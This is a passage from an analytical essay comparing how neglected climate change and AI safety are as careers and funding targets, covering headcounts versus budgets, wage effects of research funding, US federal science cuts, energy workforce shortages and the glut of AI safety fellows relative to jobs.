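A count of people is usually the better guide for someone choosing a career, and a sum of money for a donor. The two measures can differ widely. The roughly twentyfold gap between climate and AI safety researchers is worth 2.6 points for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale. If the world spends $500 billion a year on climate change and $200 million on AI safety (round numbers for illustration), the ratio is 2,500 to one, which is worth 6.8 points.

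### What a sum of money hides

Most climate spending buys equipment. A company that builds a $1 billion wind farm spends most of the money on turbines, foundations and cables. The wind farm cuts emissions, but a new climate researcher still has almost as many unsolved problems to work on. AI safety has no equivalent of the wind farm, so comparing total spending largely means comparing equipment with salaries. Comparing research budgets removes much of this distortion, though some remains because climate research needs satellites and ships.

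Pay differs between fields too. To use illustrative figures again, $1 million a year would pay for ten climate scientists at $100,000 each, but only two or three AI researchers at $400,000 each. At those rates, a climate field would have four times as many staff as an AI field with the same payroll.

Money also cannot create trained researchers quickly. The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains the problem with a simple identity. If researchers are the only input, then

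spending = number of researchers × average wage

If a government raises spending by 10% and the number of researchers cannot change, the average wage rises by 10% and nobody does any more research. A laboratory can still hire more people, but only by taking them from another.

In practice the supply of researchers does respond, but slowly. A doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree. Romer also thinks American universities may make science degrees harder to complete when more students want them, because the universities already employ teachers in other subjects and face internal pressure to preserve the relative sizes of departments. In the 1990s, 9% of white students entering university planned to major in engineering, but only 5% of white graduates had majored in it.

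Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates in natural sciences and engineering that American universities awarded each year rose from about 12,500 to 19,000, and foreign students accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Training foreign students does less for a worldwide field than for a country that wants more scientists, because some of those students would have become scientists at home.

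### How much research money goes into higher pay?

Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked for this effect in American data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He compared federal R&D spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. His data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP magazine column on the study.

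Goolsbee found that "a significant fraction" of any increase in government R&D spending goes into higher wages. The effect was strongest in defence-related occupations. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Civil, chemical and mining engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain.

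If a field spends all its funding on salaries, and its funding rises by 11% while pay rises by 6.2%, the funding buys 4.5% more research time (1.11 / 1.062 = 1.045). More than half of the increase goes to higher pay for people who were already doing the work.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50% too high because of the higher wages. A programme that seemed to produce 100 units of extra research would then have produced 67 to 77. He also argued that companies without government contracts do less research because they have to pay the higher wages too. The Forbes ASAP column says that "most of the money" went into salaries, a stronger claim than the one in Goolsbee's own summary.

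Later evidence supports the wage effect, but not the idea that research money is mostly wasted. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studied Dutch firms between 1997 and 2004. When the share of an R&D worker's wage covered by the tax scheme rose by 10%, the wage rose by about 2%. The long-run effect was slightly larger, at 2.4%, so it did not fade as more people had time to train. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined postwar changes in the R&D budgets of five major federal agencies. More money for nondefence R&D led to more innovation and higher productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210%.

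These results are compatible. Goolsbee found the largest effects in defence, which Fieldhouse and Mertens set aside. Extra money can also raise pay at first while adding to research over many years. A budget is therefore least informative just after a rapid change.

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the surge and the slowdown caused "substantial adjustment problems" for researchers and did not fix long-standing problems with scientific careers. Judged by the NIH budget alone, medical research became half as neglected in five years, but the number of experienced medical researchers cannot have doubled that quickly.

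### What a headcount hides

A headcount leaves out the resources researchers work with, and for AI research the most important of these is computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and computing power for experiments as separate bottlenecks, and notes that AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. Two safety teams of ten people are not equally equipped if one can train its own models and the other can only send questions to a company's chatbot.

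Money can also make the people already in a field more productive. An engineer who maintains software for ten researchers may add more than an eleventh researcher would. A grant that frees a professor from teaching adds half a year of expert work without changing the headcount. Spending on equipment, salaries and office rent can also be added together, whereas there is no natural way to include a satellite in a count of people.

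The biggest weakness of a headcount is that a new graduate counts for as much as the field's leading researcher. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates how much researchers differ in productivity, using a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 for one less hour of administration. Professors who can turn a dollar of funding into more knowledge should be willing to give up more salary for it, so the answers reveal how productive professors believe they are.

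Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, given the same time and funding. Within narrower fields, the ratio was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues call their results plausible upper bounds, because they rest on hypothetical choices and on professors' beliefs about themselves. The estimates correlate with publications, citations and grants, but they can't separate ability from accumulated advantages, such as a well-known name.

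If productivity follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, a ratio of 29 implies that the top tenth of researchers would produce about half the output if everyone had the same time and funding. A ratio of 52 raises their share to about 60%. Losing a few dozen of its most productive people could therefore harm a field badly, even though losing the least productive third would barely reduce its output.

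This inequality doesn't distort a comparison between fields if both have the same mix of strong and weak researchers. But a fast-growing field has a larger share of beginners. If AI safety grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, about half its people joined in the past three years. In a field that grows by 5% a year, only about 14% of people are that new. If each newcomer does half as much as an experienced colleague, a slower-growing field with 20 times as many people has the equivalent of about 25 times as many experienced researchers. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the counts themselves.

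Inequality matters much more to an individual. Suppose someone would be at the 90th percentile in climate research but at the 10th in AI safety. Even if a typical newcomer would achieve twenty times as much in the smaller field, this person would achieve 1.5 to 2.6 times as much in climate research, based on the estimates of 29 and 52. Few people's rankings would differ that much between two technical subjects, but the example shows that being well suited to a field can outweigh a very large gap in headcount.

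### A formula with both people and money

The 1/N rule extends easily to two inputs. Suppose L people work on a problem and have K dollars a year for everything except their own pay. Write w for the importance of the problem, and a and b for how much people and other inputs contribute to progress. If returns to each input are logarithmic, the value of the work is

V = w(a ln L + b ln K)

Differentiating with respect to each input gives its marginal return:

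- value of one more person = wa / L
- value of one more dollar = wb / K

Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety has 1,000 people and $100 million for other inputs, while climate has 20,000 people and $100 billion. If w, a and b are the same for both problems, one more person achieves 20 times as much in AI safety as in climate, and one more dollar achieves 1,000 times as much. The 20-fold figure is the relevant one for someone who offers only their own work, and the 1,000-fold figure is the relevant one for a donor who pays for computers.

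Many decisions involve both people and money. Suppose a funder supports a new researcher with $100,000 a year for computing and other costs. The researcher and the money together add w(a/L + 100,000b/K). The advantage of AI safety then depends on the weights, which add up to 1 here.

| Weight on people (a) | Weight on other inputs (b) | Value in AI safety divided by value in climate |
|---|---|---|
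| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 169 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

The advantage stays much closer to 20 than to 1,000 unless people hardly matter. In the climate field, $100,000 is a millionth of the money already there, so almost all the extra value comes from the person, and the advantage depends mostly on the difference in the number of people between the two fields.

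The weights can still change which field comes out ahead. Suppose climate change is 30 times as important as AI safety. A person without funding would then do 1.5 times as much good in climate as in AI safety, while a dollar would do 33 times as much good in AI safety as in climate. The researcher with $100,000 would do slightly more good in climate if the weight on people is 0.7, but about 30% more in AI safety if it is 0.5.

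A newcomer's advantage in AI safety also depends on whether the weights differ between the fields. It rises from 20 to 47 if people have a weight of 0.7 in AI safety and 0.3 in climate, and falls to 9 if those weights are swapped.

The weights can be estimated from how organisations divide their budgets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives intellectual labour a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up around 70% of American R&D spending. This assumes that managers move money between salaries and equipment until an extra dollar does as much good on either, at which point each input's share of spending equals its weight. But a field that can't find enough researchers has not reached that point, so the share it spends on salaries would be lower than labour's true weight. The 70% is also an average for all R&D, and AI safety research may depend more on computing power than most.

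The formula also assumes that money can partly replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when more of one is useless without more of the other. The formula corresponds to a value of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between computing power and research labour at leading AI companies. The two are strong substitutes in one of its models, but the elasticity is close to zero in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

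If the first model is right and also applies to safety research, adding up all spending is reasonable, because a field short of people can use more computing power instead. If the second is right, the total can be very misleading. If every researcher needed exactly $50,000 of computing power a year, a team of 100 with $2 million for computing could keep only 40 people busy, so hiring another would add nothing. Extra money would add nothing for a team of 40 that already had $5 million. Data on research computing and wages are limited, so the estimates don't show which model is closer to the truth.

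### Turning a budget into "effective researchers"

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) use a compromise between counting people and counting money in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of how much research it takes to keep technology improving. They divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers:

effective researchers = research spending / wage of skilled workers

Dividing a budget by a wage gives the number of people it could employ at that wage if all of it went on pay. By this measure, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The increase in spending alone would look larger, because pay also rose.

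In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. They prefer effective researchers to a headcount because the measure includes equipment and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who usually earn less. A researcher earning $200,000 counts for twice as much as one earning $100,000.

The second reason is only partly convincing, since pay varies much less than productivity seems to. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, one of the organisation's founders, recalls biomedical researchers saying that the best people often produce far more than others. He adds that laboratories effectively have to pay them the same.

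Two invented budgets illustrate the method. An AI safety institute spends $100 million a year, 40% of it on computing, and pays its staff $400,000 each. A climate research programme spends $2 billion a year, half of it on satellites and ships, and pays its staff $100,000 each. The average skilled worker in the economy also earns $100,000.

| Measure | AI safety institute | Climate programme | Ratio |
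|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $2 billion | 20 |
| Effective researchers, at the average skilled wage | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Effective researchers, at each field's own pay | 250 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Actual staff | 150 | 10,000 | 67 |

Dividing both budgets by the same wage leaves their ratio unchanged. The method corrects comparisons between years, when wages differ, but not comparisons between two fields in the same year. Comparing fields requires dividing each budget by its own field's wage, which gives a ratio of 80.

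Using separate wages, however, removes the adjustment for talent. If AI researchers earn four times as much because technology companies compete to hire them, an institute gets no extra safety research for the higher pay, and 80 is the better ratio. If they earn more because they are more productive researchers, 20 is better. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so the answer is somewhere in between. If climate researchers earned more than AI researchers, dividing by each field's own wage would shrink the ratio instead.

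### From talent gaps to particular skills

Effective altruists have argued for over a decade about whether their causes lack people or money. The movement had little money when it began, and in the interview Todd remembers an early salary at 80,000 Hours of about £15,000 a year. But by 2013 Holden Karnofsky described GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor".

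Todd's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 2015) called a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a particular talent would achieve much more than adding funding equal to that worker's salary. AI safety was one of its main examples. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy donors who wanted to pay for safety research but couldn't find enough people to do it.

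For biomedical research, Todd relied on the answers of four professors who were asked how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. Four professors are a very small sample, and they might have traded much less for an average researcher. Todd's main exception was the campaign against factory farming, where charities had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but not enough money to hire them.

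Todd also suggested that shortages of people last longer than shortages of money, because a donor can move money to a better opportunity in a day, while building a trusted team takes years. If so, a small headcount is stronger evidence of a lasting opportunity than a small budget. But he conceded that money has practical advantages. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, and people can easily give a cause 30% of their income but rarely 30% of their working time.

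His definition fits the two-input formula, where one more person is worth as much as aK / (bL) dollars of other inputs. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.7 on people, this is about $233,000 in AI safety and $11.7 million in climate. If a researcher costs $200,000, AI safety is roughly balanced and climate is heavily talent-constrained, even though it has 20 times as many people. A field's need for people depends on how much money it has per person, which can't be worked out from either total alone. The $11.7 million figure is unrealistic because it counts wind farms as research equipment, but the direction is consistent with Todd's suggestion that the large sums available for climate and energy might create more opportunities for talented people.

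*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an article on the EA Forum, shows the same thing with two organisations that each have ten staff. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million a year and has to turn away good applicants. Counting staff would not reveal that a suitable researcher would make more difference at the first and a donor would do more good at the second.

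Critics questioned whether the shortage of people was real. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises the writer Vipul Naik's suggestion that organisations might simply be paying too little. Todd had argued that higher salaries wouldn't help AI safety much, because few people were interested and the skills took years to learn. Goolsbee's findings partly support Todd, since one laboratory can end its own shortage by outbidding another without adding anyone to the field. But AI safety can also recruit from the much larger group of other AI researchers, and higher salaries might make a real difference to them.

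Another objection was that the whole movement can't have a single shortage. The forum post *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that the balance varies greatly from cause to cause. A reader added that the debate focused on organisations that call themselves effective altruist, which do only a small part of the work on most problems. The same bias affects headcounts of AI safety organisations.

80,000 Hours later accepted much of this. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it said that its earlier posts had caused confusion and that problems are short of people with specific skills rather than of talent in general. In April 2019 it added a warning to the 2015 article that the page might mislead readers who didn't also read the clarification. In August 2021 it added a second note, saying that the balance of money and people had changed. That balance changed again in November 2022,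 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a foundation that had made large grants for AI safety closed with it.

Recent arguments are more often about particular roles. The MATS organiser who estimated the growth of AI safety research in a 2025 post claimed in its title that the field "undervalues founders". But Qureshi's 2026 argument for working on AI risks is still based on headcount. Neither headcount nor budget measures founders well, because a founder counts as one person and one salary, although a successful founder may create jobs for ten others.

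## How many more people can climate work take on?

The energy industry could employ millions more electricians, welders and technicians, while climate science in the United States can't pay all the researchers it has already trained. A field's absorptive capacity is the number of additional people it can usefully employ in a given time. Climate work has no single figure for this, because an unemployed oceanographer can't fill a vacancy for a power-line worker. Some specialist areas may be so small that a dozen more people would make a noticeable difference.

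### Climate scientists

In a university department of constant size, a permanent post opens only when somebody leaves one. If a professor stays for 30 years and supervises ten doctoral students in that time, only one of the ten can eventually take over the post. More generally,

share of new doctorates who get a permanent post = (1 / T + g) / d

where T is the number of years a professor stays, g is the annual growth in posts, and d is the number of doctorates per professor per year. With T = 30 and d = 1/3, the share is 10% if the number of posts is constant, 25% if it grows by 5% a year, and 4% if it shrinks by 2% a year. These inputs are only illustrative, and plenty of graduates would rather work elsewhere. But unless a field is growing quickly, most of its new researchers depend on other employers, such as government laboratories.

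In the United States, many of those government jobs have disappeared since January 2025. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) uses federal personnel data to show how much each science agency had shrunk by about the end of 2025.

| Agency | Fall in staff | Connection with climate research |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Over 30% | Funds university research |
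| NASA | 24% | Observes the Earth from satellites |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | About 20% | Monitors and models the ocean and atmosphere |
| US Geological Survey | About 20% | Studies water, land and ecosystems |
| Department of Energy | 15% | Pays for climate modelling and energy research |

The whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10%. Over 15,000 people left the science agencies in 2025, according to Zhang, who reported that total before new data raised the estimate of NASA's staff loss from 12% to 24%. Formal redundancies were rare outside the National Institutes of Health. About 5,000 people accepted an offer to resign and stay on full pay for some months, and many NOAA staff retired.

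These totals include accountants and rocket engineers, so they don't show how many climate researchers left. *Cuts trigger scientific brain drain as Trump reshapes government* (Bogardus, 2026) gives a much larger loss of 117,000, but that covers all staff at agencies that lead on research, including the Forest Service. More usefully, the journal *Science* counted over 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left federal jobs in 2025, or 14% of those the government had employed, according to The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*.

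At 14 research agencies, eleven such people left for every one who joined, for a net loss of 4,224. If a fifth of them were climate researchers, which is a guess, the United States lost about 850, equal to between 2% and 9% of the 9,000 to 35,000 FTE in core climate research worldwide. The loss to the field would be smaller, because some of the 850 would have moved to laboratories abroad.

Some of those who left are continuing their work. Grist's *Trump cut their climate jobs. This secretive network found them new ones* describes the Climate Reserve, a network that pays for new posts at universities and nonprofits. It has tens of millions of dollars and expected to have placed 50 experts by the end of the month the article appeared. Former NOAA employees have rebuilt a climate website that the administration closed, according to SEJ's *Former NOAA Employees Revive Climate Site Shut by Trump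 Administration* (2026). SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026) reports that some of the scientists the administration dismissed from a national climate report are still working on it outside government.

Fifty posts are few compared with the losses, and the head of the Climate Reserve told Grist that many people were still out of work. If a post costs $200,000 a year, 50 posts cost $10 million and 850 would cost $170 million. Money is therefore scarcer than people in this part of the field, but not everyone who left wants another job. The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge* reports that the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, lost roughly 600 people in 2025, and that most of them were experienced staff who took early retirement.

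The 1/N rule is wrong here because it leaves out competition for posts. Under the rule, if a field loses 10% of its people, a newcomer's contribution rises by 11%, because 1/(0.9N) is about 1.11/N. But when the field shrank because its funding did, the newcomer competes with experienced researchers for fewer posts. Someone who wins such a post adds only the difference between their own work and that of the next-best applicant, which may be close to nothing. A donor who pays for an extra post adds more, because the field then gains a whole researcher.

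Hiring figures suggest that there are few openings for new graduates. New staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies in 2025. The Department of Energy had 116 physical scientists with less than a year's service in 2024 and only 12 in 2025, although Zhang notes that the 2025 data do not show the length of service of more than 200 others.

The National Weather Service is an exception, as it is now recruiting for hundreds of mostly entry-level posts. But the loss of experienced staff limits how quickly newcomers become useful, so an agency can be short of experts and still have too many applicants. Rick Thoman, a climate specialist who spent three decades as a forecaster with the service, says Alaska has no schools of meteorology, so forecasters have to learn its weather on the job. He says that is much harder with "no old-timers left".

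### The National Center for Atmospheric Research

Researchers also need equipment, and much of it is shared. Pampuro's *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab* reports that the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado employs 800 scientists and engineers, but it served 3,752 researchers last year. Its supercomputing centre in Wyoming runs models that few universities could run on their own machines. Closing NCAR could therefore make thousands of people less productive, even though headcounts would still include them.

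The White House announced in December 2025 that it would break up NCAR. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes emails in which officials discussed "taking action against" climate research at two of NCAR's laboratories while keeping most of its work on weather. They planned to keep funding the supercomputer but "refocus its work away from climate". More money for that computer would not help climate researchers, because the limit in this case is political.

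On 1 June 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the transfer of the supercomputing centre to the University of Wyoming. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, reported that staff were leaving anyway, equipment was up for sale and several important projects had stopped. The only precise number for those departures is eight people, from the laboratory that runs the computers. The dispute was still going on in August, when an environmental group sued to prevent the closure, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*.

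### Energy workers

Many energy companies, by contrast, struggle to hire enough workers. The IEA held three surveys of companies, trade unions and educators in 2025, and more than half of the 700-plus respondents reported critical hiring bottlenecks, according to its *Ensuring a Skilled Renewable Energy and Energy Efficiency Workforce*. IndustriALL, an international federation of trade unions, says about 60% of the more than 400 energy companies in one survey reported labour shortages. The hardest jobs to fill include electrician, power-line worker, welder and pipefitter.

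Between 2015 and 2022, demand for technical workers of this kind grew by 16% across the whole economy, but the number of people who completed relevant vocational courses grew by only 9%. In advanced economies, the energy industry also has 2.4 workers nearing retirement for every worker under 25.

The IEA expects the energy workforce to grow by 3.4 to 4.6 million by 2035 under today's policies, and two of every three new hires to replace retirees. If growth accounts for the remaining third, companies need to hire roughly 10 to 14 million people by 2035. On a net-zero path, the workforce would grow by 15.6 million jobs, slightly more than the IEA previously estimated, according to its latest outlook as reported in Down To Earth's *COP31*. These figures include fossil fuel jobs, so low-emissions jobs would grow by more than the net increase.

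Company surveys may overstate shortages, because companies that struggle to recruit are probably more likely to respond, and employers benefit if governments pay for more training. Wages are a useful check, because employers who can't find staff usually offer higher pay. In 2025 average pay rose by 3.7% in oil and gas and 3.2% in nuclear power, but by only 0.8% in renewables. These averages cover every occupation, so electricians' pay could still have risen a lot. But they suggest that renewables companies struggle to recruit partly because too few people are willing to work for the pay on offer. Only 35% of the workers in an IEA survey considered clean energy jobs to be quality jobs, according to IndustriALL.

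Money could relieve much of this shortage, though not immediately. The IEA estimates that the number of graduates entering energy would have to rise by about 40% to keep the shortage from worsening by 2030. It puts the cost of training them at about $2.6 billion a year worldwide, less than 0.1% of public spending on education. With targeted retraining, about two-thirds of oil and gas supply workers could also move easily into other energy jobs, but far fewer coal miners could.

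More workers help only if projects are ready to build. Suppose a region's grid can connect 100 new solar farms a year, but its construction crews can build only 80. More crews would raise the total to 100, but any beyond that would have to wait for grid connections. The IEA's employment surveys don't show how often projects are ready to build but short of workers. A company may report a shortage of electricians while also waiting for a permit, in which case hiring electricians wouldn't open the project sooner.

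The IEA warns in its latest outlook that too little investment in grids and storage could delay renewable energy, Down To Earth reports. But part of the grid constraint is a shortage of labour, since grids need line workers and have 1.4 people approaching retirement for every young person who joins. Training line workers would therefore help even where a lack of grid connections is holding back solar farms.

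### Small specialities in a large field

Researchers and policy specialists who work on climate change are spread unevenly over its problems. Carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it), solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) and research on extreme warming may be among the smaller areas. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, argues that people should ask how neglected a solution is, not how neglected the problem is. One of its examples is nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go into preventing it, but only a small fraction of that amount goes into finding ways to grow food without sunlight afterwards.

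Its climate example shows how easily such a judgement can go wrong. The post says that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests and other carbon stores. A reader replied that this was "very wrong empirically", because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions, and recalled that conservation receives more philanthropic money than all climate work does.

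Part of the difficulty is deciding where an area ends. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, gave the example of a company that makes medical tests from an unusual type of molecule. It has almost no competitors if we count only companies that use that molecule, but many if we count everyone who makes medical tests. Similarly, a team developing a new way to capture carbon dioxide may be the only one using its method, while hundreds of others work on the same problem.

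Some specialist climate projects are hiring in small numbers. Spark, a climate nonprofit, runs a programme tracking how wetlands and other sensitive ecosystems release more greenhouse gases as they warm, an effect often missing from climate models. According to Grist, the programme is hiring two people through the Climate Reserve, one to coordinate measurements in five African countries and the other to turn the results into policy recommendations. The Data Foundation, a think tank, has taken on four people for projects that make climate data more reliable, such as working out why two groups get different methane estimates from satellites. These numbers cover only particular projects, so the specialities as a whole are larger.

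### How much difference can a neglected area make?

Being small doesn't by itself make an area a good choice, because a small area usually covers only a small part of the problem. The 1/N rule can take this into account. Suppose N people work on a problem with the constant k, and n of them work on an area that accounts for a share s of k. Then

value of one more person in the area = s × k / n

If people are spread in proportion to each area's promise, s equals n/N and the result is k/N in every area. An area with 100 of a field's 20,000 people has 0.5% of the staff. A newcomer there achieves twice the field's average if the area accounts for 1% of k, but only a fifth of the average if it accounts for 0.1%.

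The same formula shows when a climate speciality could match a smaller field. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, 20,000 work on climate change, and k is the same for both. A climate speciality of 100 people would have to account for 10% of everything promising in climate work to be as good a choice as the average AI safety job. A speciality of 20 people would need only 2%. Some specialities quite possibly meet this standard, but few can, since all the shares add up to 100%. AI safety has neglected areas too, so comparing the best climate speciality with the average AI safety job would be biased towards climate.

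A good opportunity also tends to attract people once others recognise it. In the example where 100 people work in an area with 1% of the promise, the area can take on only 100 more before it is no better than the rest of the field. At 25% growth a year, that takes 3.1 years. If growth didn't slow, a student who began a five-year doctorate today would finish it when the area had about 300 people, and would achieve only two-thirds as much there as in the average climate job.

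However, the first people to enter an area may deserve some credit for those who follow. Feng argues that money put into a little-known area can draw other donors' attention and so have a larger effect than the original contribution alone. Similarly, an early researcher who shows that a method works could bring in dozens of others, though this is a benefit only if the newcomers would otherwise have done something less useful.

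Very small areas have the opposite problem. *A cause can be too neglected*, another forum post, points out that the first people in an area have to build knowledge from scratch, often in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner. Specialities within climate research are more productive because they can draw on the larger field. Someone who studies solar geoengineering, for example, can use existing climate models and learn from the people who built them. This is another reason the cuts at NCAR matter even to researchers who never worked there.

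The value of a speciality can also depend on what others in the field achieve. A reader of the 2023 post observed that research on food after a nuclear war is worth less if other people make nuclear war less likely. Likewise, research on extreme warming is worth less if officials pressing for emissions cuts bring emissions down quickly.

In one of the most detailed replies to the 2023 post, the writer accepts that a great solution to a less pressing problem can be a better choice than an average solution to a top one. The writer doubts that solutions differ enough to make climate change the best choice for someone mainly concerned about existential risk, but would like 1 to 5% of such people to work on the most promising and neglected climate solutions. The writer also thinks a single solution is too narrow a target for a ten- or twenty-year career plan, because the best opportunities will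 probably have changed by then. A student could instead learn climate modelling, which is useful for studying carbon removal, solar geoengineering and extreme warming, and choose among them later.

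## How many more people can AI safety take on?

AI safety can probably take on several hundred new people a year, but fellowship programmes may train more than 2,000 in 2026. The field has plenty of beginners but is short of experienced people who can supervise research, run organisations and choose what to fund. Its largest funder has more money than its staff can easily give away.

### From application to fellowship

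Most newcomers to safety research start with a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. MATS runs one of the largest programmes, and its *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), an unsigned MATS analysis that is not on the organisation's main website, reports that about 2,200 people applied and 108 (5%) took up a place. The analysis gives inconsistent figures for how many people reached the last stage, ranging from 600 to 1,059, so there were five to nine finalists for every offer.

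Other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants to its research fellowship and thinks similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or 6%.

Someone who applies to several programmes has a better chance of getting an offer than these rates suggest. Ten applications, each with an independent 3% chance of success, would give a 26% chance of at least one offer. But the programmes look for similar qualities, so the strongest applicants probably get several offers and many others get none.

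Some programmes reportedly admit fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places explains only some of the rejections. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post last updated in September 2026, divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and people who are unlikely to suit the work. Only the near misses could fill extra places straight away. If a tenth of the people MATS rejected were near misses, that would be about 200 people, enough for nearly two more cohorts.

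### More fellows than jobs

One estimate from April 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. It is based partly on unpublished research, and its author had been in the field for only four months.

The larger programmes account for about a quarter of that number. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year, which would mean 360 fellows a year if each were as large as the summer cohort. Anthropic has had over 200 fellows since early 2025, or perhaps 120 a year, and Pivotal had 38 places in 2025. The post on rejections lists about two dozen other research and policy programmes above the introductory level. To make up the rest, these would need to average 60 to 80 fellows each, about twice as many as Pivotal. This is possible if the estimate includes large part-time programmes, but the estimate may be too high.

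Most fellows seem to have found work in the field so far. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 80% worked in AI safety. Clay judged who worked in AI safety quickly and without a formal definition, and could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field are probably less likely to do.

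This success rate can't continue with such large cohorts unless the field starts growing much faster. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found safety jobs in 2026, they would add 1,600 people to a field of about 1,400 FTE, which has been growing by 20 to 30% a year. There are somewhat fewer fellows than fellowships, since 11% of Clay's sample did another fellowship afterwards, and some fellows are students who will return to their degrees. Even so, the share of this year's fellows who find safety jobs soon will probably be much lower than 80%.

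Job advertisements show the same pattern. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was a main skill for 43% of them.

| | Number a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who finish research programmes | 2,000 to 2,500 | Estimate for 2026 |
| All advertised posts | about 1,220 | Three-year average from Weronika's data |
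| Advertised posts that need research skills | about 520 | Three-year average from Weronika's data |
| Openings in a field of 1,400 that grows by 25% | about 490 | 350 new posts, plus 140 to replace leavers if 10% leave |

There are therefore four or five fellows for each advertised research post, and many of those posts are too senior for them. The real ratio could be lower, because the number of advertisements may have risen since 2023, one advertisement can cover several jobs, and organisations fill many posts without advertising. But fellows also compete with everyone who already works in the field.

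Most advertised posts require skills other than research. Nearly half of those at AI companies needed information security skills, while 37% needed research skills. Among 349 leadership posts at all kinds of organisation, 52% needed management skills and only 9% needed research skills. However, the job board's tags record only the most important skills for each post. Fellowships train few people for these jobs. Someone who can run an organisation's finances or recruitment may be more useful than another research fellow, but has fewer programmes for entering the field.

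### Too many applicants and too few hires

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. They told him organisations lacked senior people to supervise junior ones, even where they had money for salaries. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. A few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

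A team might reject hundreds of applicants and leave a post empty because supervising any of them would reduce its total output. Suppose a senior researcher produces 4 units of useful work a year and a junior produces 1. If the junior takes up a third of the senior's time, the team gains 1 unit and loses 1.33, so it is worse off even if somebody else pays the salary. If the junior takes up only 5% of the senior's time, the team gains 0.8 units overall.

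Taking on the first junior could still be worthwhile. The team would lose about 1.3 units in total over four years of supervision, and a junior who then became a senior researcher would make up for that within months. But by then the junior might work somewhere else. Each organisation therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even though the field would benefit from more of it.

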